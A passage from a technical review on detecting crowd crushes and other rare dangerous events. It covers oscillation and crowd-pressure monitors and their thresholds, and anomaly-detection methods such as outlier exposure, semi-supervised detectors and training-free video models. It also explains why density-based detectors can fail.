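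6. Move the three-minute interval forward by one second and repeat.

The method doesn't have to recognise or track anybody. Random measurement errors are spread over many frequencies, while the oscillation is concentrated in a few, so its peak can stand out even in poor video. Bad camera calibration also doesn't change the frequency, which is why the uncorrected Love Parade clips were usable. In Pamplona the peak was already clear when people were moving less than the width of a body.

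An operator would still have to decide how high a peak must be to raise an alarm. The three-minute interval also delays the alarm, although a narrow crowd oscillates faster and might need only about a minute of video. At the Love Parade, Helbing and Mukerji could see irregular motion in parts of the crowd from 16:34. At 16:39 the fire brigade reported that people had been run over, and a considerable number had fallen before 16:48. A monitor that needed three minutes of video would have used three of the five minutes between the first visible irregular motion and the fire brigade's report.

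### Turbulent or periodic?

Helbing and colleagues called the irregular motion at the Hajj "crowd turbulence", and Helbing and Mukerji used the same term for the Love Parade. Gu and colleagues reject the term for the crowds they studied, because turbulence is chaotic and the motion they measured was periodic.

The disagreement is partly about words. Helbing and colleagues say that the likeness to turbulent fluids is limited, as they saw no large eddies. They rely more on a comparison with earthquakes, because stress builds up until the crowd suddenly slips, with many small displacements and a few very large ones. The crowds also differed, as the pilgrims were trying to move forward while the people in Pamplona were standing and waiting. Gu and colleagues argue that stop-and-go waves change people's speed while the Pamplona oscillation changes their direction, so the same mechanism can't explain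 both.

Crowd pressure rises whenever velocities vary more, whether or not the motion is periodic. The spectral monitor detects a steady rhythm, so it might miss a dangerous crowd that moves in irregular jerks. Nobody seems to have run both analyses on the same recording of a disaster, which would be the simplest way to compare them.

The referees who reviewed the San Fermín paper for *Nature* raised further doubts in the published *Peer Review File*. One asked whether findings from a single festival would apply elsewhere, such as at a stadium concert. This referee remained unconvinced by the theory after the revisions and suggested that people might just be shuffling to make room for newcomers. Another pointed to a 2013 experiment in which up to 600 people waited in a 10-by-10-metre enclosure, at up to six per square metre, and did not oscillate. A third asked whether the results could be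 used to warn that a crowd was becoming dangerous. The reply, which included the Love Parade analysis, satisfied the second and third referees.

Gu and colleagues accepted the point about the experiment. They replied that dense crowds do not have to oscillate and that the Pamplona crowd itself goes still when the mayor appears on the balcony. This limits the method, since a spectrum with no sign of oscillation doesn't prove that a crowd is safe. People can be squeezed against a barrier without swaying.

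In *When legs and bodies synchronize*, Chatagnon, Chraibi and colleagues (2026) suggest that the motion could come from people trying to stay upright, an explanation that needs no unexplained friction term. They simulated people as upper bodies balanced on legs. When a push moves the body away from the feet, gravity pulls it further over and the legs step to catch up. Depending on the settings, either waves of high density travelled through the simulated crowd or everybody moved in circles, taking about 12 seconds per circle. But the simulated space had no walls, because its opposite edges were joined, while in the Pamplona measurements the distance between the boundaries set the period. Filming similar crowds in squares of different widths would help decide between the two explanations.

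A detector can work before researchers agree on the mechanism, just as sailors used falling air pressure to predict storms without a full theory of weather. But the reason to expect a warning sign to work in places nobody has filmed depends on having the right mechanism.

### Thresholds are hard to transfer

Helbing and colleagues acknowledge that the critical values depend on *R*, the radius over which they average densities and velocities. A larger *R* smooths out differences between one spot and the next. If it covered the whole crowd, every spot would have the same average velocity and the crowd pressure would be zero. The figure of 0.02/s² is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the radius used to calculate it.

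Camera errors could also cause false alarms. At six people per square metre, a crowd pressure of 0.02/s² corresponds to a spread in velocity of about 6 centimetres per second. The video method used in Pamplona had an error of 5 to 10 centimetres per second in each direction for a single window. If errors of 5 centimetres per second varied independently from window to window, they would produce a reading of 6 × (0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.03/s² in a motionless crowd, which is enough to set off the alarm.

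Density thresholds have a similar weakness because people differ in size. Helbing and colleagues had to multiply the Hajj densities by 0.7 to make their measurements agree with a standard curve of walking speed against density. This adjustment treats ten pilgrims as taking up as much room as seven people in the population used for the curve. *From Crowd Dynamics to Crowd Safety* (2008) also links the extreme densities at the Hajj to the pilgrims' body sizes, and recommends crowd pressure over density for identifying critical places and times.

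Later researchers have nonetheless used the numbers as general rules. *The Impact of Position Errors on Crowd Simulation* (2018) treats 0.02/s² as the start of turbulence and 0.04/s² as the start of a stampede. Recalibrating the threshold for each camera and site with ordinary footage would be safer. This adds back some of the work that a known warning sign was supposed to save, but it still requires no recording of a disaster.

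Crowd pressure is also an indirect measure of harm because, despite its name, it is not a force. Helbing and colleagues think the mechanical pressure on people's bodies probably rises with it, at least on average, but they did not measure that pressure. Simulations can calculate forces directly, and *Macroscopic wall pressure and microscopic contact load in crowds without egress* (2026) treats the force on the walls and the load between people as separate quantities. Checking either quantity against a real crowd would require sensors on barriers or bodies.

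### Forecasts from disorder and fluctuations

Harding and colleagues looked for a sign that would be cheaper to compute than forces. They used mutual information, which measures how well one quantity predicts another. For people's positions *x* and headings *θ* it is

*I*(*X*, Θ) = Σ *p*(*x*, *θ*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *θ*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*θ*))],

and they averaged the results for the two coordinates of position. When everybody in the same part of a room heads the same way, position predicts heading and the mutual information is high. When headings are random, it falls to zero.

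They tested the idea on a 450-person simulation of the 2003 fire at the Station nightclub in Rhode Island. Mutual information fell close to zero after about 50 seconds, and the average force first peaked at about 65 seconds, close to when the official investigation placed the real crush. Across the simulations, the correlation between mutual information and force was −0.571, so a straight-line relationship would account for about a third of the variation in force. Mutual information also dropped temporarily in an idealised evacuation, where the force soon died away, so the sign can give false alarms.

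The Pamplona results raise a more serious problem, because an alarm based on disorder might not have gone off while hundreds of people there swayed together. As that crowd became dangerous, neighbours moved in more similar directions, which would tend to make position a better predictor of heading.

In *Can high-density human collective motion be forecasted by spatiotemporal fluctuations?*, Bottinelli and Silverberg (2018) tried to predict a sudden wave in the crowd at a 2005 Oasis concert in Manchester. They had 42 seconds of usable security video. From the first 23 seconds, before the wave appeared, they measured small movements at 556 points and calculated which points tended to move together. The strongest pattern closely matched the path the wave took, even though the analysis used no theory of how people behave.

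Predicting when the wave would come was much harder. Looking back, Bottinelli and Silverberg found that the patterns changed about one second before the wave came into view. The strongest pattern had also intensified twice earlier, when about 20 people pushed toward the stage and no large wave was in view. One second is too little time for anyone to act, and one wave is not enough to establish how often the signal would be wrong.

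### Alarms without a disaster

The San Fermín crowd oscillated in all four filmed years, yet nobody has reported a serious injury in more than a century of opening ceremonies. Physics Today suggests that this is because side streets around the square relieve the pressure when people push toward the edge, whereas the Love Parade crowd was stuck in a narrow entrance with few ways out. A monitor in Pamplona would have detected a real physical state each year, in which nobody controls the movement of many tonnes of people. But all four alarms would have been false if their purpose was to predict deaths.

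The same seems to be true of crowd pressure. Gu and colleagues do not calculate it, but the average squared velocity in their crowds rose to a few hundredths of a m²/s². For people who stay in the square, velocity averages about zero over time, so this figure is nearly the same as the variance. Multiplying it by six people per square metre gives more than 0.1/s², at least five times the level at which the Hajj crowd became turbulent. The comparison is rough because the two research teams measured velocity differently and some of the figure is camera error. Still, it is hard to treat 0.02/s² as a line between safe and deadly crowds.

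One of the five oscillating crowds ended in disaster, but that ratio isn't an estimate of precision, because researchers picked these crowds for being famous or easy to film. Other figures give only a slightly better estimate. Helbing and colleagues wrote in one paper that turbulent waves occur at dozens of events a year, and in the other that they occur at hundreds. If turbulence came before every one of the dozen or so serious crowd accidents a year, an alarm for turbulence would have a precision of about one in three with 36 turbulent events a year, and one in 25 with 300.

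Low precision might be tolerable if the response is mild. Pausing the inflow for ten minutes does little harm, and it makes sense once a crowd has begun to sway, even if nobody would have died. Clearing a square in response to the same alarm would be harder to justify. An operator could also take the exits into account and respond more strongly on a closed ramp than in a square with open side streets.

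Recall is just as uncertain, because some disasters may give no gradual warning. McGill University's *McGill-led study could help event organizers prevent crowd crushes and stampedes* (2026) reports research suggesting that surges may develop gradually, as repeated pushing builds up and becomes synchronised between neighbours, which would help early detection. But after the West Bengal accident of October 2026, police investigated whether a misleading warning of a collapse had set off the rush, according to Stephen N R's *Kolkata stampede* (2026). If it did, the crowd may have been moving normally until moments before the rush.

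Better estimates would require recordings of many dense crowds, chosen before anybody knows how the event will end and all analysed the same way. Deaths are too rare to be the only outcome measured, so the organisers would also need to record when and where people fainted, fell or had trouble breathing, and how many did. Force sensors on the barriers could show whether crowd pressure or the strength of the oscillation follows the load on people's bodies. Laboratory experiments can't replace such records. In *Large-scale pedestrian flow experiments under high-density conditions* (2017), volunteers at high density stopped walking unless the researchers told them to keep pressing forward.

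## The case for supplying the missing examples

Staged and simulated crowds differ from real ones, but an imperfect example may be better than none. A normality model has no information about the danger, so it has to treat every departure from normal as equally suspicious. Training on examples of the danger can help it distinguish the departures that matter from those that don't.

Knowing which attribute signals danger can greatly improve detection. Suppose a detector measures 100 independent attributes of each scene, all following a bell curve in ordinary footage, and a dangerous event raises one of them by four standard deviations. The operator accepts false alarms on 1% of ordinary scenes. The density rule adds up the squared deviations of all 100 attributes, so it catches only about 11% of the events because random variation in the other 99 hides the rest. A detector that uses only the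 right attribute catches about 95%. Hoshen's birds with long beaks posed the same problem, and a few pictures of such birds would do much to solve it.

But a detector that learned to rely on the wrong attribute would catch only 1% of the events, no more than random alarms would. Supplying examples therefore helps only if they resemble the real event in the attributes that matter for detection.

### Borrowed examples: outlier exposure

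Steinwart and colleagues trained their detector against artificial points spread evenly over the feature space. This works badly for photographs, because nearly all such points are static, which is easy to tell from any photograph. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) instead used large collections of real images and text.

Their main experiments start with a classifier, a network that gives an input *x* a probability *f*_c(*x*) for each of *k* known classes. The anomaly score is −max *f*_c(*x*), so an image is anomalous if the network isn't confident about any class. The trouble is that networks are often confident about things they have never seen. Outlier exposure corrects this by training the network to minimise

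E_in[−log *f*_y(*x*)] + *λ* E_out[*H*(*U*; *f*(*x*′))].

The first term is the ordinary training loss, averaged over normal images *x* with correct class *y*. The second is averaged over borrowed outliers *x*′. It compares the network's answer with *U*, which gives every class the same probability:

*H*(*U*; *f*(*x*′)) = −(1/*k*) Σ log *f*_c(*x*′).

The weight *λ* was 0.5 for images. With ten classes, suppose the network gives a borrowed image a 91% probability of being a truck and 1% for each other class. The penalty is about 4.15, and it would fall to its minimum of about 2.30 if every class got 10%. Training therefore makes the network less confident about the image, and the anomaly score rises from −0.91 toward −0.10.

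The original gains were large. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8%, and the false-positive rate at 95% recall fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, AUROC rose from 64.9% to 92.2%. The outliers helped even when they looked unlike the anomalies in the test. For example, a network trained on house numbers became better at flagging emojis after exposure to ordinary photographs.

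The variety of outlier examples mattered more than their quantity. When Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to 10 outlier classes, its average precision was 78.5%. With 30 classes it rose to 85.1%, and adding more barely helped. Normal images with added noise were useless as outliers because the network memorised the noise pattern.

Later tests have been less favourable. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) used borrowed images that shared no categories with the test anomalies. An earlier version of their benchmark had allowed overlap, which turned the task into ordinary classification. The table shows AUROC for a standard classifier with and without outlier exposure. Near outliers are those that are harder to tell from normal images.

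| Normal data | Test outliers | Without exposure | With exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.03% | 94.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.73% | 96.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.27% | 88.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.76% | 81.41% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.34% | 84.84% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.13% | 89.02% |

The gains nearly vanish on ImageNet-200, which has larger and more varied images. Part of the difference may come from a shortcut available in the CIFAR tests, where the normal and borrowed images came from different collections and the network could reduce its loss by learning the quirks of each. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes this kind of overfitting as a common problem with borrowed outliers. One of the near test sets also came from the same larger collection as the borrowed images, so learning that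 collection's quirks would improve the network's score. In the ImageNet-200 test, the normal and borrowed images shared a source, so the network had to rely on what the images showed.

Results from November 2026 support the same conclusion. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 85.78% for plain outlier exposure, with 100 ImageNet classes as normal data and 800 others as outliers. But at 95% recall, it flagged 69.17% of the normal images. A newer variant lowered this to 63.57%, but it also lowered the AUROC to 80.78%.

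Outlier exposure can also make the classifier worse at its original task. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that it cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. A camera system that operates in new weather and lighting every month would often have this problem.

Some tasks may lack a large, varied archive of outliers to train on. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting faults in industrial machines from their sounds. Developers can then generate artificial outliers, for instance by sampling from the sparse edges of each normal class in a network's feature space. In one object-detection test in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), outliers generated this way gave an AUROC of 88.70%, close to the 90.18% from real ones.

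### Learning from a handful of real cases

If a few recordings of the event do exist, it would be wasteful to ignore them. Deep SAD, which *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) introduced, adds labelled examples to Deep SVDD, the method that trains a network φ to place normal inputs close to a centre *c*. Apart from a term that keeps the network's weights small, it minimises

(1/(*n* + *m*)) Σ ‖φ(*x*ᵢ) − *c*‖² + (*η*/(*n* + *m*)) Σ (‖φ(*z*ⱼ) − *c*‖²)^*s*ⱼ.

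The first sum covers *n* unlabelled inputs *x*ᵢ, which the method assumes are mostly normal. The second covers *m* labelled inputs *z*ⱼ, with *s*ⱼ = 1 for normal ones and *s*ⱼ = −1 for anomalies. The parameter *η* sets how much the labels count. For anomalies, the exponent −1 gives the reciprocal of the squared distance, so a labelled anomaly at a squared distance of 0.1 from the centre adds a penalty of 10, while one at a squared distance of 4 adds only 0.25. Training therefore moves normal inputs towards the centre and known anomalies away from it.

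Deviation networks (DevNet) learn the anomaly score directly. Sperl, Schulze and Böttinger explain in *A³* (2020) that these networks keep the scores of normal inputs close to a fixed bell curve and require known anomalies to score at least a set distance above it.

*Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* compares anomaly detectors across dozens of datasets. With labels for only 1% of the anomalies, DevNet had an average precision of 0.555 on tabular data, while the median for detectors trained without labels was 0.365. A few labelled examples don't help every method, though. Deep SAD scored only 0.379 on tabular data, and on images it scored 0.268, below the median of 0.360 for detectors trained without labels.

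Specialised methods also lose their lead quickly. With 10% of anomalies labelled, CatBoost, a general-purpose classifier, scored 0.715 on tabular data, compared with 0.666 for DevNet, a specialised method. With five labelled anomalies, LimiX, a large pretrained model for tables, scored 0.641, compared with 0.578 for a specialised method. A developer with a handful of real cases in 2026 should probably try a general pretrained model first.

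### Whole videos as examples

Multiple-instance learning works with labels for whole videos, which take far less effort than marking when each event happens. The developer cuts each video into segments, often 32, and treats the video as a "bag" that is anomalous if at least one segment is.

Most methods build on a design that Sultani and colleagues published in 2018. A network gives every segment an anomaly score between 0 and 1. Training then takes one anomalous video with segments *a*ᵢ and one normal video with segments *b*ⱼ, and minimises

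max(0, 1 − maxᵢ *f*(*a*ᵢ) + maxⱼ *f*(*b*ⱼ)).

The loss uses only the top-scoring segment of each video. Suppose the highest score is 0.7 in the anomalous video and 0.4 in the normal one. The loss is 1 − 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.7, and training pushes the first score up and the second down. The reasoning is that the top segment of the anomalous video is the most likely to show the event, while the top segment of the normal video is certainly a false alarm. If the network initially picks the wrong segment of the anomalous video, it trains on a mistake, but comparison with many normal videos should gradually lower the scores of ordinary scenes.

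Coarse labels are worth a lot. In surveillance-video tests in *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, Sultani's method had an average precision of 0.398. Isolation forest, a standard detector that uses no labels, scored 0.143. Surprisingly, the best result, 0.453, came from Deep SAD after the researchers simply copied each video's label to all its segments, wrong as many of those labels must have been. (Scores for video detectors depend heavily on how researchers evaluate them, so small differences mean little.)

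This approach saves labelling, but it still needs videos of the event. A developer could use the Love Parade recordings as anomalous bags. With so few disasters to train on, though, the network might learn to recognise the concrete ramp in Duisburg instead of the disaster, since the ramp also separates the anomalous videos from the normal ones.

### Building violations of a rule from ordinary data

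Sometimes people know what must not happen even though nobody has recorded an example of it. In *When Rule Violations Are Rare*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) train detectors for rules of the form "if A, then B". Such a rule is broken only when A is true and B is false, and that combination may be missing from the training data.

Take an invented rule for a crowd: if the ramp is full, the exit is open. The archive contains full ramps with open exits and empty ramps with closed exits, but never a full ramp with a closed exit. The method, called chimera training, fills the gap as follows:

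1. Train a network on ordinary recordings to recognise the separate concepts, here "ramp full" and "exit open", from human labels.
2. Take the network's internal features for two different recordings and join them. One half stands for the ramp and the other for the exit.
3. Work out the correct label from the rule. If the ramp is full in the first recording and the exit is closed in the second, the combination breaks the rule.
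4. Train a second network to predict this label from the joined features.
5. To check a new recording, use its own features for both halves. The anomaly score is one minus the predicted probability that the rule holds.

Nobody has to create a realistic picture of the disaster, and the labels are exact because they follow from logic.

Ascárate and colleagues' method had an average AUROC of 0.833 on animated videos of colliding shapes, 0.899 on photographs and 0.724 on real videos of people and objects. A simpler method that multiplied the probabilities of the concepts, as though they were independent, scored 0.750, 0.821 and 0.490 on the same three tests. Without the artificial combinations, the original system scored 0.500 on all three, because its training included no violations and it classified everything as normal. When the researchers replaced their step-by-step evaluation of each rule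 with a single network, the scores hardly changed, so most of the improvement came from the supplied violations.

The method needs a person or another program to supply the right rule, and labels for every concept in that rule. It will miss any danger that breaks no stated rule. Rules that software extracts from data can reflect coincidences, and those rules would cause false alarms about harmless but uncommon scenes.

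### Describing the danger in words

The simplest way to describe the missing examples is to list their names. In *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a language model generated the names of 100 classes that might appear besides the normal ones. Adding those names to an image classifier reduced the average false-positive rate at 95% recall from 42.77% to 31.68%, without any outlier images. On close-up images of textures, however, the rate rose from 57.85% to 62.16%.

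LAVAD, a video detector from 2024, goes further and needs no training videos or labels from the operator. A vision-language model, which has learned to connect pictures with text, writes captions for frames sampled densely from the video. A language model prompted to act as law enforcement then rates how anomalous each description is, according to *Sparse Reasoning is Enough* (2025). LAVAD still clearly outperformed older detectors trained on unlabelled or purely normal video, according to *Towards Training-free Multimodal Hate Localisation with Large Language Models* (2026). Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Video Anomaly Detection*, add that such methods can explain their alarms, which would help a guard decide whether to believe one.

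"Training-free" is a slightly misleading name, because the underlying models learned from enormous collections of pictures and text that probably include many fights, fires and car crashes. The operator relies on examples that other people recorded. This suits dangers that are rare at any one site but well documented elsewhere, such as crowd crushes, and helps less with dangers that nobody has written about.

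Newer systems mainly address speed and context. *EventVAD* (2025) first divides a video into events, which reduces errors in long recordings. The system in *Sparse Reasoning is Enough* sends only some frames to the large model and scores the rest by comparing them with frames it has already scored. The system in *Geometry-Aware Semantic Reasoning for Training Free Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses sound as well as video and takes 1.69 seconds per frame, compared with 2.03 for LAVAD. At that speed, a live system could examine roughly one frame every two seconds for each camera.

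Prompts have to be specific. *Towards Training-free Multimodal Hate Localisation with Large Language Models* found generic anomaly detection inadequate for hateful videos and used prompts written for that purpose. Crowds are harder, since a caption such as "a dense crowd at a festival" could fit both Pamplona and Duisburg. A single frame can't show a slow oscillation, so a language model would probably need the measured motion as well as the captions, which means somebody must already know the warning sign.

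### Bias toward the supplied examples

Every method in this section can make a detector better at finding the supplied anomalies and worse at finding others. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) measured this in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*. They trained Deep SVDD on normal data alone and Deep SAD on the same data plus one type of anomaly, then compared recall on each type of anomaly at a fixed false-positive rate.

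On data about misuse of mobile-phone radio frequencies, recall rose from almost zero to more than 93% on the supplied anomaly type and a close relative of it, but fell by more than 50% on two other types. An operator who had tested only the first two types would have seen a large improvement and missed the decline.

The damage was worst when the anomalies Ye and colleagues supplied looked like normal data. With pictures of tops as the normal class and shirts as the supplied anomaly, recall improved on pullovers but stayed the same or dropped sharply on items such as boots. When the supplied anomaly was a trainer, which looks nothing like a top, recall rose to at least 80% on trainers, sandals, boots and bags, and changed little on the rest. This is probably because the network has to change its model of normal data much more to separate shirts from tops than to separate trainers from tops.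 Supplying both shirts and trainers helped overall, but recall on trousers still fell with all three mixtures tested.

This seems to conflict with *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), in which outliers close to the normal data improved detection more than distant ones. But that comparison used a single independent test collection, so it could have missed losses on particular types of anomaly. Hendrycks and colleagues found a mild version of the same trade-off in 2018. Giving difficult outliers more weight improved detection of the hardest anomalies but slightly weakened detection of simple noise.

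More recent evidence suggests that the bias is common but avoidable. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* trained detectors on some types of anomaly and gradually increased the share of unfamiliar types in the test. When the training anomalies were obvious and the new ones subtle, DevNet and similar methods started out best, then dropped sharply and fell behind general-purpose models. In one test on metal nuts, half of the anomalies were of unfamiliar types, and DevNet gave those types scores close to zero, while LimiX detected both familiar and unfamiliar types. Detectors that modelled only normal data were steadier than DevNet, but most performed poorly overall.

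An operator can limit the harm from misleading examples by running a normality model alongside the detector trained on them and responding to either alarm. In the invented case with 100 attributes, each detector could use half of the 1% false-alarm allowance. Recall would still be at least 92% if the examples pointed to the right attribute. If they pointed to the wrong one, recall would be about 8%, compared with 1% for the misled detector alone. This is a good safeguard against bad examples, but recall will still be low in that case if the normality model is weak.

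### Testing whether stand-ins transfer

A high score on staged or simulated events shows only that the detector recognises staged or simulated events. Holding some of them back for testing doesn't solve the problem, because they share actors or software with the training events. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) similarly argues that the images usually used to test outlier exposure are so unlike the normal ones that they represent practical situations poorly.

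Some researchers have designed stricter tests. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests detectors on near outliers after training them only on far ones, and vice versa. Sperl and colleagues trained on two families of network attack and tested on four, including the original two. A single overall score could therefore look respectable even if the detector missed many of the new attacks, so recall on the new families has to be reported separately.

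In a convincing test for crowd crushes, researchers would train the detector on staged, simulated or borrowed examples and set its threshold on ordinary footage. They would make every choice, including which version of the detector to keep, without using recordings of real disasters. They would then run it on real disasters from several places and on many hours of footage of dense but safe crowds, such as the one in Pamplona. For each disaster, they would compare its recall with that of an otherwise identical detector trained without the added examples, at the same false-positive rate. If the added examples do not improve recall on real disasters, the training has not transferred, even if the detector does well on new examples of the kind it was trained on.

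The test also needs a check for shortcuts. If every simulated crowd in the training data is dangerous and every real one is safe, the network can succeed by recognising computer graphics. Simulated safe crowds should therefore count as ordinary data, and a detector that raises alarms on them has learned to detect something other than danger. Harmless crowds staged by volunteers should also count as ordinary data when they use the same hall and coloured vests as the staged dangerous ones.

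Such a test still requires some recordings of the real event. Ascárate and colleagues acknowledge that they could train their method without violations but needed real ones to measure its AUROC. A few disasters can still be useful for testing a detector even if they are far too few to train it, provided that nobody used them to build it.

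## Are dangerous events statistically unusual?

A detector trained only on ordinary footage can catch a crowd crush only if the crush looks unusual in the features it measures. Emmott and colleagues call this the "outliers-as-targets" assumption. It can fail through "swamping", where dangerous cases lie among ordinary points or are hard to pick out from irrelevant outliers. It can also fail through "masking", where dangerous cases resemble each other so closely that they form a dense cluster, and a detector that estimates density from data containing them treats the cluster as normal.

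Experiments with images revealed a stranger failure, in which detectors ranked unfamiliar pictures as more normal than the ones they had learned from.

### Unfamiliar images that scored as more normal

A generative model learns the density of its training images well enough to produce new ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such a model also gives a low density to images unlike those it was trained on, so that they could be flagged. The paper used Glow, a normalizing flow, which turns images into simple random noise through reversible steps, so the density of any image can be calculated exactly. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, the negative log-density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density.

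| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits, MNIST) |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers, SVHN) |

In both cases the model gave the unfamiliar images a higher density. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of about 1.08 bits per value averages about 3,300 bits per image. Glow also gave images of house numbers a higher density after training on celebrity faces or on ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs. Two other kinds of generative model failed in the same way, and averaging five Glow models didn't help.

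Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, cite an AUROC of 6.4% for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images of house numbers. Reversing every decision would have worked far better in this case, but it isn't a general solution, because a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density than house numbers.

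Nalisnick and colleagues traced the problem to variance. House-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so they lie closer to the centre of the distribution, where the density is highest. For a simplified version of Glow, the gap in average log-density is approximately

(1/(2σ²)) · (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²).

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and the α values depend on the network's weights. The three numbers are how much the variance of CIFAR-10 exceeds that of the house-number images in each colour channel. Squares can't be negative, so different weights would not have reversed the order. Making images greyer raised their density, as expected from this account.

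A simpler case shows why the point of highest density can be a bad example of normal data. Suppose each of 3,072 pixel values independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. In almost every image, the squared values add up to within a few hundred of 3,072. An image with every pixel at 0 has a density e¹⁵³⁶ times higher than an image with a total of 3,072, but the distribution would practically never produce it.

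Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* how a good generative model can give unfamiliar images a high density without ever generating them. Probability is density times volume, so a region with high density can still have almost no probability if its volume is tiny. If a model puts one millionth of its probability into an interval one billionth of a unit wide, the density there is 1,000, but only one sample in a million falls there. Simple images can occupy such tiny regions because they vary in fewer independent directions than complicated ones. Kamkari and colleagues therefore estimate the number of these directions around each image, and accept the image as normal only if both this number and the density are high. Their detector matched or beat the best methods built on the same generative models.

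A tightly packed crowd that moves as one also varies in fewer ways than a loose crowd, so a generative model of crowd video might rank it as especially normal. This is speculation, since these experiments used still images.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes a dispute between those who blame the mismatch between high density and typical samples and those who blame errors in the estimated density. Others argue that low-level features, which are similar across datasets, dominate the density and drown out what the picture shows. Several repairs follow from these explanations:

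- A typicality test also flags inputs whose density is too high.
- A likelihood ratio compares the main model with a model of the background.
- A complexity correction takes into account how well a program such as PNG can compress the image.
- An ensemble method penalises inputs on which several models disagree.

More recently, *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) used a pretrained network to estimate which images have similar content. According to *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), most older fixes still reduce the evidence to one or a few numbers derived from the overall likelihood.

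The reversal may matter less for detectors that measure a few chosen quantities. Kim and colleagues tested a normalizing flow on 47 datasets of tabular measurements, most with fewer than 100 features. Its average AUROC was 0.858, the best of 14 methods. By their definition, the reversal did not occur on any of the datasets, which they attribute to the data having fewer features and weaker correlations between them. A crowd detector that measures density, average speed and variance of velocity is more like these detectors than like Glow.

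However, Kim and colleagues' definition makes failures hard to find. The flow fails only if most rival methods beat it and each of them does so by more than a set margin, so a single rival that is barely ahead rules out a failure. They also chose each method's settings to maximise its average AUROC on these same datasets, which is impossible for an event nobody has recorded. The high average is good evidence that density can work on a few measurements, but a new user should expect somewhat worse results.

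### Density depends on the units

Better density estimates would not solve this problem. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) showed that the density rule can label the same event anomalous on one measurement scale and normal on another, even if the detector has the exact density on both.

Let *x* be a measurement with density *p*_X(*x*), and let *z* = *f*(*x*) be the same measurement on another scale, where *f* is smooth and reversible. A short interval of width d*x* becomes an interval of width |*f*′(*x*)| d*x* but contains the same share of the data. Therefore

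*p*_Z(*z*) · |*f*′(*x*)| d*x* = *p*_X(*x*) d*x*, so *p*_Z(*z*) = *p*_X(*x*)/|*f*′(*x*)|.

The density falls wherever the new scale spreads points apart and rises wherever it pushes them together.

For example, one engineer might measure crowding as people per square metre, *ρ*, and another as square metres per person, *a* = 1/*ρ*. The slope of this conversion has size 1/*ρ*², so the probability density on the second scale is *ρ*² times the probability density on the first. Suppose crowding in a public square follows *p*(*ρ*) = e^(−*ρ*), an invented distribution with an average of one person per square metre. The table compares an almost empty square with a packed one, using the anomaly score −log *p* (natural logarithm).

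| | Anomaly score, people per m² | Anomaly score, m² per person |
|---|---|---|
| Almost empty (0.1 people per m²) | 0.1 | 4.7 |
| Packed (6 people per m²) | 6.0 | 2.4 |

The packed square is more anomalous than the empty one on the first scale and less anomalous on the second. Suppose both engineers' detectors use the correct density for the same square and raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary observations. The first detector raises an alarm above 4.6 people per square metre. The second raises nearly all its alarms when there is less than one person per 100 square metres, and it does not respond to crowding until the density passes about 14.6 people per square metre. The densest parts of the Pamplona crowd reached nine, so only the first detector would have raised an alarm there.

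Le Lan and Dinh proved that a suitable scale can produce almost any ranking. Choose any continuous scoring function *s*(*x*) that stays above some positive number, and define the new scale by

*f*(*x*) = ∫₀ˣ *p*_X(*t*)/*s*(*t*) d*t*.

The transformation's slope is *p*_X(*x*)/*s*(*x*). Dividing the old density by this slope gives the new density, which equals the chosen function *s*(*x*). If *s*(*x*) = 1 everywhere, all points get the same density and the detector can't rank them. A typicality test also fails, because every point has exactly the average log-density. With several features, stretching just one is enough to produce this result.

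Requiring the data to follow a familiar distribution doesn't help. Le Lan and Dinh showed that when the data have at least two features, the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one can be swapped without changing the overall distribution. Their method twists a small region around the two points until they trade places.

Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely choose scales to mislead a detector. But cameras and image formats transform scenes in ways that nobody designed with the danger in mind. A supporter of the density rule could fairly reply that sensible units contain useful knowledge, and that safety engineers count people per square metre for good reason. But a supporter who argues this accepts that the detector needs some knowledge of the danger.

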